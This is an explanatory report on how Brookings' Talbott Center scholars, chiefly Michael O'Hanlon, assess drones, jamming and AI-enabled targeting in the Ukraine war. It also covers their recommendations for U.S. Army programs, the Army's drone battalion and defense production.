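# Brookings Talbott Center Analysis of Drones and AI in the Ukraine War

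## What is the Talbott Center, and which weapons is it trying to explain?

The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology is the defense research center of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the center's scholars have used the war to study how drones, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence affect combat, and to advise on which forces the United States should build. Michael O'Hanlon, the center's director, has said more about the subject than any of its other scholars.

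The weapons range from a small quadcopter carrying an explosive to software that recommends targets to a commander. In public debate, people tend to call all of them "AI drones", which hides large differences in how they work and how much a human still controls.

### The center and its record on the war

The center is part of Brookings's Foreign Policy program. Brookings sorts its research into three themes: American leadership (grand strategy, alliances and international institutions), national security (defense budgets, war planning, nuclear weapons and new technology), and transnational threats (such as terrorists, rebels and criminal networks). Work on drones belongs mainly to national security, but it also relates to transnational threats because armed groups and cartels use drones too.

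Serving officers work alongside the civilians. Each year the center hosts Federal Executive Fellows, whom the U.S. military and other security organizations consider rising leaders. In early 2026, Brookings' online roster included Colonel Matthew Garvin of the U.S. Air Force and Colonel Tomohiro Sato of the Japan Air Self-Defense Force. A Brookings page from that winter also listed Commander Jared Silverman of the U.S. Coast Guard as a fellow at the center. The roster also included many nonresident fellows, among them Caitlin Talmadge, Sarah Kreps and Colin Kahl.

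Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike and a Brookings trustee, gave the Foreign Policy program $15 million, which Brookings called its largest commitment from an individual donor to a single research program. The gift supported the center for five years and endowed a chair in defense and strategy. With the gift, Brookings renamed the center for Strobe Talbott, a journalist and diplomat who had been Brookings' president from 2002 to 2017. Talbott died on November 26, 2026, according to Brookings' *Reflecting on Strobe Talbott* (2026).

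O'Hanlon was the first holder of the Knight chair. He is also director of research for the Foreign Policy program, and he was still director of the center in August 2026, according to a Brookings curriculum vitae of that date, *Michael E. O'Hanlon* (2026). He came to defense policy from a technical and budgetary background. According to his Brookings biography, *Michael O'Hanlon*, he earned his first degrees in the physical sciences at Princeton, worked as an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office from 1989 to 1994, and sat on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, an outside advisory panel, from 2021 to 2025.

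The center and Brookings's Center on the United States and Europe jointly produce a series on the war, *The Talbott Papers on Implications of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. The series aims to understand the conflict, help end it, adapt European security to it, and trace its effects on Asia, the Middle East, and food and energy markets. Its stated aims don't include studying weapons technology, and none of the four most recent papers focuses on drones or AI. Steven Pifer wrote in December 2023 about putting Ukraine on a path to NATO membership. Pavel Baev wrote about Russia's weakness in the Baltic in March 2024 and Vladimir Putin's nuclear brinkmanship in May 2024. Angela Stent wrote about Russia's standing in the world in April 2025. The papers are not always by the center's own people. Stent, for example, is not on its early-2026 roster.

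The center's drone analysis appears mostly in commentaries, public events and interviews. In autumn 2026, Brookings featured a center commentary titled "The fog of tech", an event on Pacific deterrence with Admiral Samuel Paparo, a working group on the defense industrial base, and policy papers by the military fellows. An earlier panel on defense innovation, listed by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, included O'Hanlon, Talmadge, and speakers from the RAND Corporation and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

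O'Hanlon's longer work on military technology predates the invasion. O'Hanlon (2022), a policy brief from January of that year, draws largely on his September 2018 report *Forecasting change in military technology, 2020-2040*. Much of what he has said since the invasion amounts to checking events against that forecast. His Brookings biography lists among his recent articles a proposal with Paul Stares for a new security concept for Ukraine and one with Lise Howard for a new security architecture for eastern Europe. He has discussed the war's drones mostly in shorter pieces and at public events. The dates of those remarks matter because a comment about FPV drones from 2023 and another from 2026 may concern quite different machines.

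In the 2022 brief, O'Hanlon wrote that modern militaries have come to rely heavily on moving vast amounts of data around the battlefield. An ordinary FPV drone is an extreme case, because it is useless without a steady stream of data to and from its pilot.

### One FPV attack, step by step

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the picture from a camera in the drone's nose, and usually steers it straight into the target. The technique grew out of hobby racing. The Irregular Warfare Center, a U.S. Defense Department body, traces its military use in Ukraine to grassroots efforts to modify small commercial drones during the eight years of mostly static trench fighting in the country's east before the full-scale war began in 2022. Russian forces copied the practice.

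An attack normally begins with a reconnaissance drone, which has a good camera and circles high enough above the front to watch several roads and tree lines at once. When its crew spots a target, such as a vehicle, they pass the location to an FPV team in a dugout some kilometers back. The team fits a warhead to its own drone and launches it. The pilot flies toward the location, often with directions from the reconnaissance crew, finds the vehicle through the FPV drone's camera and dives at it. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead so its crew can see whether the hit did enough damage or the team should send another drone.

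Drones are attractive because they are cheap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in CNAS (2026) that a soldier in a trench can steer a commercial drone with a $500 payload into a $5 million tank. That comparison leaves out the drones lost to jamming, weather or pilot error on the way. Still, Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn, all former Pentagon officials or advisers, wrote in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline kill zone. Their figure covers drones of every kind, so it doesn't measure what AI contributes.

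The attack depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Electronic warfare, which means jamming, faking or locating an enemy's signals, targets these links. The simplest jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency the drone uses to receive commands, so its receiver can no longer pick them out.

Geometry favors the defender at the end of the flight. In open air the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. If the pilot transmits with power P_p from a distance d_p, and the jammer with power P_j from a distance d_j, the ratio of noise to command at the drone is roughly

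(P_j / P_p) × (d_p / d_j)²

Suppose a drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot and 100 meters from its target, which carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The pilot is 100 times farther away than the jammer, so in open air the noise reaches the drone 100 squared, or 10,000, times as strong as the command. Directional antennas and frequency hopping reduce the disadvantage, and a real battlefield is messier than open air, but the drone is still most exposed in the last few hundred meters, where the pilot most needs the link. Diving makes the link worse because hills and trees then come between drone and pilot, and the picture can break up even without a jammer. Jamming doesn't require rare equipment. CNAS notes that soldiers detect and sometimes jam drones with radios popular among hobbyists.

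Both armies have looked for ways around jamming. Ukraine attacks the jammers, and Horowitz and colleagues describe how its strikes on Russian electronic warfare and radar sites allow drones to fly deeper. There are also two ways to make the drones themselves harder to jam.

The first is to remove the radio. A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of very thin glass fiber that unwinds behind it as it flies, carrying commands and video as light. The enemy has no radio link to jam and no transmission to use to locate the pilot, who also keeps a clear picture until impact. However, the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosive or battery, the fiber's length limits the drone's range, and the fiber can snag or break.

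The second answer is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone through the last stretch to the target. The pilot flies as before until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. The software then compares each camera frame with the previous one to find where the target has moved, and corrects the drone's course to keep the target in the center of the picture. If the link fails, the drone continues toward the target. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works this way. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report that a drone with the TFL-1 can continue on its own through Russian jamming after a human has chosen the target. Because this type of tracker depends on the camera image, it can still be defeated by smoke, shadow or a target that drives behind a building.

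All of this concerns the close fight, combat between ground forces at and just behind the front line. Drones used farther back are larger and are controlled differently. Ukrainian drones now hit roads, depots and radar sites 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, according to Horowitz and colleagues, who give the example of the American-supplied Hornet, which costs less than $10,000 to produce. A direct radio link from a trench doesn't work at these distances, and one substitute is a satellite link. In February 2026 Ukraine succeeded in restricting Russia's use of Starlink, the commercial satellite network, on its long-range drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that this revealed Russian pilots had been steering drones in real time at ranges once associated with strategic weapons. It also showed that operators who rely on someone else's satellites lose the link if their access is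 cut off.

### Three uses of AI, and who decides

Reports from Ukraine often fail to distinguish terminal guidance from two other uses of AI, target recognition and decision support. Target recognition software searches video or other sensor data for objects that look like tanks, trucks or soldiers. Decision support programs gather information from many sources and help commanders choose what to strike. AI-enabled targeting is a broader term for using machine learning to find, identify or rank targets, whether or not a human makes the decision to fire.

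Autonomy, the degree to which a weapon carries out a task without human control, is a spectrum, Horowitz and Kahn argued in October 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, and they point out that American bombs in the Vietnam War already steered themselves onto bridges that humans had chosen as targets. By that standard, terminal guidance on an FPV drone is an old capability that now costs less. It also doesn't need the large language models behind today's chatbots. The drone's software has to do one narrow job on a small computer, often with older computer-vision methods, and Horowitz and Kahn see no clear operational value yet in giving such weapons a language model.

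Of the three uses at the front, terminal guidance has most clearly become part of the weapon, and Ukraine has it in combat. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR in late October that Russia and Ukraine both fly AI-powered drones, though that label covers more than one function. It is much less certain how many of the drones launched from the trenches on a given day carry such software. Jake Steckler, a former U.S. Army aviation officer who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, among others, found that drone autonomy was improving but still required "significant pilot involvement". Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, was describing American forces, which are not under the same pressure as Ukraine's, so his finding applies only partly to Ukraine.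 It does fit the TFL-1, which relies on a pilot to find and mark the target.

Target-recognition software can mark objects on a screen for an analyst, who can ignore them, or it can run on a drone that may attack whatever it recognizes, in which case the machine is selecting its own targets. In October 2023, Ukrainian developers said they already had drones that could identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object without an operator. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* cites this claim with alarm about the assumptions in such systems. Four months later, most Russian and Ukrainian drones still had human pilots and were not broadly networked together, according to CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). Both statements can be true, because a developer can demonstrate a capability, or use it on a few missions, years before an army relies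 on it.

The gap has narrowed since, but it has not closed. Kakissis reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, which implies that it does not lead them yet. As of late 2026, recognition software that assists a human viewer appears to be established, while attacks by drones that choose their own targets appear to be confined to trials and limited use.

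Decision support is easier to overlook because it doesn't strike anything itself. Curtis Buzzard, who led the U.S. and NATO commands that assist Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years, has described Ukrainian command posts that combine drones, electronic warfare, artillery, intelligence and data. *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026) gives good first-hand evidence that the posts he visited normally work this way. It is weaker evidence about AI, since a command post can combine drone video and artillery on shared screens without machine learning. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, goes further, describing a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". But "dictated" seems too strong, because in the same passage he says that this speed comes from fusing human command with drones and data.

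Most U.S. military AI is narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Steckler credits these tools with significantly increasing the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but he says this brought no strategic success and did not fundamentally change how the United States fights. Producing target lists faster helps a staff that has more drone video than it can watch, but someone still has to know which targets matter.

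Horowitz and Kahn distinguish three decisions that people make. Leaders first decide to begin an operation. Commanders and their staffs then choose targets, sometimes from a list recommended by software, which is not itself a weapon. Finally, an operator uses a weapon, which may be more or less autonomous, against one of those targets. In a typical FPV attack in Ukraine, the last two steps can take just a few minutes and involve only a handful of people in a dugout, but a human still makes both decisions.

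Terminal guidance changes when the pilot's decision to strike becomes final. With a fiber-optic drone, the pilot watches until impact and can turn away if the truck proves to be an ambulance. With terminal guidance and a dead radio link, he can't call off the strike after marking the target, even if he was wrong about what it was.

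## How much do Brookings scholars think drones and AI have changed warfare?

As of August 2026, Michael O'Hanlon thinks drones have "revolutionized the close fight" in Ukraine, largely because the front there has barely moved for years. He doesn't think they have transformed land warfare everywhere. AI has little to do with his argument, although before the invasion he expected it to help drive the next big change in war.

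### What O'Hanlon expected before the invasion

O'Hanlon has been making 20-year forecasts since 2000, when he sorted military technology into 29 categories in his book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*. He predicted revolutionary change in only two, computer hardware and computer software. He expected robotics, including drones, to advance fast, but not at a revolutionary pace. O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, conceded that he had underestimated robotics and that it had belonged on the list too. By then the Pentagon owned some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles. In a companion paper, Brookings' *A Retrospective* (2018), he wrote that drones and other robotics had "moved to the forefront of warfare", partly through the hunt for al-Qaida.

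For the years 2020 to 2040 he kept the 29 categories and added 10, one of which was artificial intelligence and big data. He started from physics, to see what was possible at all, then read the engineering literature and took his estimates to experts, including some at the national weapons laboratories. Each technology received one of three ratings:

- **Moderate:** performance improves by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent, over the 20 years.
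- **High:** performance improves by perhaps 50 to 100 percent.
- **Revolutionary:** the technology can do important battlefield tasks that it cannot even attempt today.

O'Hanlon called these terms subjective and somewhat imprecise. In his synopsis, he thought that computers and robotics had probably already gone through revolutionary change since 2000 and would keep changing fast, and that AI would also see breakthroughs. Swarms of robots, serving as both sensors and weapons, might "truly come of age". He expected most sensors and most large vehicles to change much more slowly. He said only that nobody could dismiss the possibility that all this would amount to a military revolution.

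O'Hanlon wrote in 2018 that a drone able to fly for 10 hours and 100 kilometers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a quadcopter with a range of about a kilometer cost hundreds. He correctly concluded that armies would be able to afford drones in large numbers, but long-range drones became cheaper than his figures suggested. By 2026 Ukraine was striking at similar distances with drones like the Hornet, which cost under $10,000 each. That is less than a tenth of the price O'Hanlon gave, though the two aircraft aren't equivalent, since a drone that only has to reach a target doesn't need 10 hours of endurance.

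He was also right about jamming. In 2018 he warned that American forces had grown used to enemies who couldn't interfere with their communications, and that a more advanced opponent would. He noted that some Pentagon research documents already ranked electronic warfare among the fastest-changing threats.

His timetable for autonomy was less useful, because it gave readers little warning of how soon drones might be able to attack vehicles on their own. In 2018 he passed on an estimate from General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the United States might be about a decade away from being able to build a robot that decided when to shoot and whom to kill. O'Hanlon (2022), in *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, judged that such a robot was still close to a decade away. Less than two years later, Ukrainian developers claimed to have drones that attacked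 military targets without an operator. Recognizing a tank by its shape is much easier than deciding which person to kill, so Selva's estimate may still prove right about the machine he had in mind.

O'Hanlon's caution about the word "revolution" comes from a debate in the 1990s, when many American strategists believed a revolution in military affairs was under way, meaning a change in technology, doctrine and organization large enough to make older ways of fighting ineffective. O'Hanlon disagreed. In *Putting the digital revolution in context* (Defense News, 2021), he recalled how such beliefs had misled policymakers. Before the Kosovo war of 1999, enthusiasts expected NATO air power to intimidate Serbian militias easily. But aircraft that stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses had trouble finding small units through the spring cloud. He also thought the same enthusiasm had influenced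 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who insisted on a small force for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In that article, O'Hanlon considered a true revolution more likely in the next 20 years than it had been in the last 20. But he doubted it would match the one around the Second World War, which produced blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and the atomic bomb. He doubted this because nuclear weapons would still be the ultimate deterrent, and because precision strike and robotics were already about 30 years old, counting from the first cruise missiles.

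### Little on AI once the war began

On November 1, 2022, Brookings held an online panel to ask how predictions about new technology had fared in Ukraine and whether the nature of war had fundamentally changed (Brookings, 2022). The organizers listed hypersonic missiles, drones, loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target), electronic warfare, cyber weapons and disinformation, but not AI. The panel took place earlier in the war, before either army flew FPV drones on anything like today's scale.

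A Brookings paper on air power discusses the failures of Russia's air force in the war. Those failures also affect drone warfare, because Russia never won control of the sky over Ukraine. An air force that could fly freely behind the front could bomb drone workshops, depots and crews. Neither side has one, so each army has had to rely more on what it can launch from the ground.

Brookings scholars have written little about AI in this war. O'Hanlon's detailed paper on military AI, *The role of AI in future warfare*, predates the invasion and concerns imagined battles up to 2040. When he discussed the lessons of Ukraine in the summer of 2026, he talked mainly about drones.

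### The static-front argument

On August 26, 2026, O'Hanlon discussed the Ukraine and Iran wars with the editor Vago Muradian on a podcast about land warfare. Defense & Aerospace Report's *Brooking's Michael O'Hanlon on Lessons from the Ukraine and Iran Wars* (2026) covers topics including drones in close combat and the future of land vehicles, but not AI. American Rheinmetall, the U.S. branch of a German arms maker that builds armored vehicles, sponsored the episode.

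Laird (2026) published a detailed summary five days later in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. Robbin Laird, a defense analyst, presents O'Hanlon's remarks as support for his own theory of how forces should be organized. His account is therefore more reliable on O'Hanlon's main points than on how firmly O'Hanlon holds each one.

According to Laird, O'Hanlon says mass-produced drones now do much of the work artillery used to do along a static front of about 600 miles. Troops there can hardly move without being seen, and the tank is no longer the usual means of destroying the enemy. But O'Hanlon says these changes depend on the front staying still. When lines stay fixed for years, both sides can fill the air above them with drones until anything larger than a soldier on foot is hard to move and keep from being destroyed. An attacker with room to maneuver is harder to stop this way, because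 the defender can't place tens of thousands of FPV drones in advance along every possible route.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this condition matters. Along a front of 600 miles (about 966 kilometers), an army that receives a million FPV drones a year can use about 2,740 a day, or slightly under three per kilometer. With four million a year, it could use about 11 per kilometer each day.

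Now take a smaller case. A defender has 1,200 drones a day and knows that the attack will come along one 100-kilometer stretch, so it has 12 drones per kilometer. If the attack could come along any of four such stretches, an even split leaves three per kilometer on each, and three-quarters of the drones will be in the wrong place. Suppose the defender can move half of those misplaced drones in time. The density where the attack comes then rises to 7.5 per kilometer. In general, with D drones a day, k possible stretches of L kilometers each, and a share m of the other drones arriving in time, the density at the point of attack is

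(D / L) × [1/k + m × (1 − 1/k)]

On a static front, m is close to 1, because the defender has weeks to notice a buildup and shift its crews. Against a fast attack, m may be close to 0. Average density also understates the advantage of staying put. Crews who have spent months on the same ground know its tree lines and roads, and have dugouts, antennas and stocks of drones in place.

The calculation doesn't address whether the front is static because of the drones. The order of events supports O'Hanlon's view. The line had largely settled by the end of 2022, after Ukraine retook Kherson, and FPV drones arrived in huge numbers only later. Mines, trenches and artillery could evidently stop an offensive without them. But drones now help to keep the line where it is, since neither army can gather vehicles for a breakthrough without being seen and hit. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*,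 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a battlefield that the two armies have shaped, "defined by drone warfare and drawn to a stalemate".

If drones can keep a front from moving once it has formed, O'Hanlon's exception for wars of movement may apply only to their opening weeks. An attacker who failed to win quickly would give the defender time to bring up drones and dig in. O'Hanlon takes long wars seriously, and Laird reports that he faults the Pentagon's war games for concentrating on the first days or weeks of a conflict with China. By the same reasoning, a European war that began with rapid movement could still end up looking like the one in Ukraine.

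### Korea and the Baltics

O'Hanlon thinks a war in Korea would be the possible war most like Ukraine's, because the likely front is predictable and heavily fortified, and both sides have had decades to dig in. The line between North and South Korea is roughly 250 kilometers long, much shorter than the front in Ukraine, so a million drones a year would provide about 11 per kilometer per day there, compared with three in Ukraine. O'Hanlon had already suggested in 2018 that the United States might use drone swarms as a defensive shield if North Korean artillery attacked Seoul.

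Still, the comparison isn't perfect. Korea's mountains would block radio links that work across the flat fields of eastern Ukraine. Having decades-old fortifications also doesn't mean that either side would start a war with a stock of drones or trained pilots. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of shells, but North Korea has a lot of artillery, so drones there might supplement the guns more than replace them.

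According to Laird's summary, O'Hanlon sketches a war in the Baltics in which NATO counterattacks around the Russian forces instead of straight at them, possibly even through Ukrainian territory, while both sides jam heavily. Russia could not know the route in advance, and jamming would weaken many of the drones it had nearby. Drones would still matter, but they would be less likely to decide the campaign than they are along the Ukrainian front.

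O'Hanlon's earlier work is less reassuring about the same region. In a scenario from his Brookings essay on AI, Russian troops without insignia seize a farming village in Estonia or Latvia, and NATO has to bring an army across the Atlantic and the Baltic Sea to push them out. In this scenario, swarms of explosive quadcopters attack aircraft at NATO bases, other drones strike trains and road convoys, and underwater robots lie in wait outside the ports.

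He made his own estimate of how many underwater robots would be needed. The approach to Riga, the Latvian capital, is about 40 miles wide near the port, so a single line with one armed robot per mile would take 40. Several lines, with spares for losses, might take 200 to 500 robots and cost no more than several hundred million dollars, which even Russia could afford. If NATO jammed their communications, the robots could follow a program that moved them occasionally to close gaps, without a central computer tracking where the gaps were.

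The two accounts are compatible because the 2018 scenario is about places an army can't avoid. A NATO column can choose where to break through, but its fuel and ammunition have to come through a few ports, bridges and railways. A defender can concentrate drones on those without guessing the route of the attack. Ukraine's strikes on roads and depots well behind the Russian front suggest that such attacks are now practical on land. So drones may endanger NATO's supply lines in the Baltics even if Ukraine's close fighting would be hard to repeat there.

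### Revolution or evolution?

Outside analysts disagree about whether to call the change a revolution. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, argued in a 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that the war has brought a revolution in military affairs. Stacie Pettyjohn took the opposite view in *Evolution Not Revolution*, published by the Center for a New American Security in February 2024. That was before fiber-optic drones were common at the front and before Ukraine's current campaign of strikes behind Russian lines, so her judgment was reasonable at the time but shouldn't be taken as an assessment of the war in 2026.

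Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In 2018 O'Hanlon called change revolutionary if it made old weapons, tactics and operational approaches obsolete while making new ones possible. Some old tactics are now obsolete along the Ukrainian front. For example, a commander who lines up a company of armored vehicles within view of the enemy will probably lose them. But most of the old weapons are still useful. Both armies still use tanks, mines and artillery, though they use tanks more cautiously.

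There is also a good case that the basic idea is old. O'Hanlon's AI essay cites a 1998 RAND Corporation study of an Iraqi armored attack on Saudi Arabia. RAND estimated that about 10,000 air-delivered weapons, each releasing 40 small munitions that found their own targets, could destroy several thousand vehicles and stop the assault, for several billion dollars. Destroying an armored column from the air without aiming at each vehicle was therefore a Cold War ambition that American engineers had largely achieved by the 1990s. FPV drones let a much poorer army do something similar, one cheap weapon at a time. That supports Pettyjohn's word for the technology, but it doesn't show what happens when both sides have millions of such weapons.

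Horowitz and colleagues put drones' share of casualties in the kill zone at 75 to 85 percent. That doesn't by itself prove a revolution in warfare, because the share depends heavily on how infantry attacks. When soldiers creep forward in twos and threes, artillery has to fire many shells to hit one of them, while a drone pilot can follow a single man to his dugout. Mines, missiles and shells have more to hit when a company drives forward in a column.

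The drones' share of casualties also depends on the supply of other weapons. In a hypothetical sector where drones cause 80 of 100 casualties, a delivery of shells that lets artillery cause 60 more would reduce the drones' share to 50 percent, even though they are just as deadly as before. Drones are one reason soldiers move in such small groups, so a high share does reflect their influence. But planners can't use it to predict what drones would do to an army that attacked differently or had more artillery support.

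The Iran war of 2026 is a useful comparison with Ukraine because it had no static front. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), the United States dominated the skies with traditional air power and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, or about 110 drones a day. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. These losses aren't broken down by weapon, so it is unclear how much damage the drones did. But the war shows that an army can use drones in large numbers without trenches and against an opponent that controls the air.

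O'Hanlon drew a related lesson from Iran. In the Gulf Wars, American radar aircraft could find armored vehicles from far away and direct weapons onto them, and almost nobody could do the same to American forces. Laird reports that O'Hanlon saw this advantage reversed in 2026, when Iran used surveillance with Russian help to hit U.S. partners in the Gulf precisely. Battlefield transparency, in which sensors make it hard for forces to move or gather unseen, therefore extends beyond Ukraine's front. O'Hanlon's static-front condition describes the limits of FPV drones well, but the spread of good surveillance and long-range drones doesn't depend on a static front.

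AI could also loosen this condition. The defender has to know roughly where to put people because today's FPV drones need a crew within range. In 2018 O'Hanlon imagined small robots that shared information and gathered wherever the enemy's defenses were weakest. Long-range drones that could find vehicles and divide the targets among themselves would let a defender keep its drones in one place and send them to whichever route the attacker chose. In the formula above, m would rise toward 1 even in a war of movement. So far, though, the revolution O'Hanlon sees in the close fight has come mostly from cheap drones with human pilots.

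## What do they say the U.S. military should change?

O'Hanlon wants the Army to keep buying armored vehicles and to learn much more about fighting with drones. He thinks drones dominate close combat mainly where the front is static. An army that may have to fight a war of movement therefore still needs vehicles that can carry soldiers under fire, but it also needs people who understand a static front like Ukraine's. Two other Brookings authors, writing about the Iran war, worry more about American bases and ships than about the trenches.

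### Tanks, infantry vehicles and aircraft

Most of O'Hanlon's advice on individual programs comes from the podcast of August 26, 2026. According to Laird, O'Hanlon is comfortable with the Army's plan to upgrade the M1 Abrams, its main battle tank, and with the competition to build the XM30, a tracked vehicle that will replace the Bradley in carrying infantry into battle. Laird gives no separate reason for either judgment, but the static-front argument probably explains both. Soldiers crossing open ground need armor against shell fragments and machine guns, whatever drones can do along a fixed line.

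Military.com's *How Ukraine’s Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite* (2025) described the Army's hopes for a lighter Abrams with a remote-controlled turret and better protection from drones. The current Abrams is so heavy that a disabled one needs two recovery vehicles to pull it out, which can leave all three exposed to more drones. The Army was also exploring attacks in which drones go first and tanks fire from defended positions behind them. In October, Army Times (2025) reported a plan to give soldiers the new version, the M1E3, for testing by the end of 2026.

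The podcast's sponsor, American Rheinmetall, has a direct interest here because the Army picked it in 2023 as one of two companies to develop XM30 prototypes. Nothing suggests this affected O'Hanlon's answer. He had already predicted in 2018 that most large vehicles would change slowly.

He also supports the MV-75 Cheyenne, a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. He would reserve it for carrying troops, since speed and range improve their chances of arriving, and leave reconnaissance to uncrewed aircraft, which can send back information without risking a crew. The Army had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it canceled a planned crewed scout helicopter.

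O'Hanlon is less happy with a plan for a fourth battalion of Rangers, the Army's elite light infantry. Laird says he is skeptical of the plan's trade-offs in squad size.

### The drone battalion

O'Hanlon's sharpest criticism of the Army is about one battalion. In November 2025, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, traveled to Kyiv with Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Chris Donahue, who commanded the Army in Europe, to meet Ukrainian drone commanders. That month the Army told the 3rd Battalion of the 504th Parachute Infantry Regiment, a unit of about 600 soldiers in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, to study dedicated drone forces such as Ukraine's. The battalion held its activation ceremony in Germany in January 2026. An Army official said in DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026) that the unit drafted and tried out a plan for how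 a drone battalion would support a brigade.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ousted George in April. In August the acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, ordered the battalion to return to ordinary airborne infantry duty after Saber Junction, an exercise in Germany that ran into September. Michael Gordon broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on August 19, and the trade site DroneXL (2026) summarized it the next day.

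An Army official told the Journal that the battalion would "refocus on its core warfighting tasks". This fits what LaNeve calls a back-to-basics approach. His planning document, the Army Azimuth, told soldiers to counter enemy drones but stressed "the fundamentals of Soldiering", as Sampson (2026) reported in Military Times.

The Army also presented the change as the normal end of an experiment. It said the battalion would hand over its findings to inform decisions about which units and weapons to have. One official told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026), that the Army had always planned to reconsider the unit's future after the summer exercises. But the official also said most people had expected the drone work to continue while George was chief.

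O'Hanlon told the Journal that George had begun to see how much the war in Ukraine had changed close-range fighting. He called any setback to George's work "deeply regretful and dangerous". On the podcast a week later, he was careful not to claim he knew LaNeve's reasons. According to Laird, O'Hanlon worried that new leaders are tempted to undo a predecessor's main project because it isn't theirs, and that "vendettas" among the Pentagon's civilian leaders might be spreading to the generals. He also said that energy, fitness standards and an inspiring manner don't make up for getting the big strategic decisions wrong.

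Some evidence supports his suspicion. Several current and former officials told CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* (2026) that the decision came amid tension between LaNeve and the officers who had championed the unit. This is anonymous testimony about a motive, so it doesn't prove much. Officials cited by the Journal said the Army also canceled plans for senior Ukrainian officers to speak at its maneuver warfare center at Fort Benning. That cancellation is harder to explain as the scheduled end of an experiment.

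Still, LaNeve has a reasonable case. Six hundred soldiers could never fight a drone war alone, and the Army might do better to teach every infantry platoon to use drones than to keep the skill in one battalion. The Pentagon also remains interested in drones. It is spending $1.1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones, which it wants by early 2028, and U.S. Central Command has set up its own task forces with one-way attack drones.

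But buying drones doesn't teach an army how to use them. When the news broke, the Army had named no unit to take over the battalion's work. The battalion also used only about one in 750 of the active-duty Army's roughly 450,000 soldiers, and it was learning about a kind of fighting that O'Hanlon thinks the Army could face in Korea. Even someone who thinks wars like Ukraine's are unlikely could support committing that many soldiers, so O'Hanlon's objection is consistent with his caution about drones.

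Senators Jeanne Shaheen, Thom Tillis and Angus King and Representative Michael Turner pointed to the same gap in a bipartisan letter on September 1 (Senator Shaheen's office, 2026). They asked what data and analysis the decision was based on, and whether it came from the Army or from Hegseth's office. They also asked for a briefing by September 21 on how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine. Driscoll, one of the letter's two recipients, had already submitted his resignation, and his last full day was September 2.

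The battalion was due to present its Ukraine lessons at Saber Junction as its last act in the drone role, according to a later report in DroneXL (2026). In October, LaNeve told an Army conference in Washington that the service was "not walking away from modernization". He announced that the Futures and Concepts Command, which plans the future force, would become U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems, according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026). The renamed command is an obvious place to send the battalion's findings, but renaming it doesn't replace the 600 soldiers who practiced with drones full time. On November 17, President Trump nominated LaNeve as permanent chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump nominates LaNeve as top Army officer* (2026), so senators can ask him about the battalion before they vote.

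### Factories and budgets

O'Hanlon expects that the next big war could be long, so he wants factories that can raise output quickly. This surge capacity requires the country to pay in peacetime for spare floor space, machine tools, trained workers and stored parts that it may never need. Laird reports that O'Hanlon credits the Pentagon with "small and medium-sized steps" but wants a dramatic expansion. The most urgent shortage he sees is in Ukraine, which is running low on interceptors against ballistic missiles, and Ukrainians are dying as a result. According to a Brookings summary (2026), O'Hanlon and Michael Poznansky also want "rapid redress" of American munitions shortages, though they don't expect the shortages to undermine deterrence of China.

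Faster production reduces the stockpile an army needs when war begins. If the army uses c weapons a month, factories make p a month, and they need T months to catch up with demand, the stockpile has to cover roughly

(c − p) × T

For example, an army might use 80,000 small drones a month, about a million a year, while its factories make 10,000 a month. The army would have to start with 840,000 drones if the factories needed 12 months to catch up, or 210,000 if they needed three. The Pentagon's planned purchase of 300,000 would last a little over four months at these rates.

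Surge capacity is especially useful for drones because they become outdated quickly. Stockpiled drones may be nearly useless once the enemy learns to jam their radios, but a factory can switch to a new radio. Large missile interceptors stay useful for longer but are harder to make quickly, so a country needs to store more of them.

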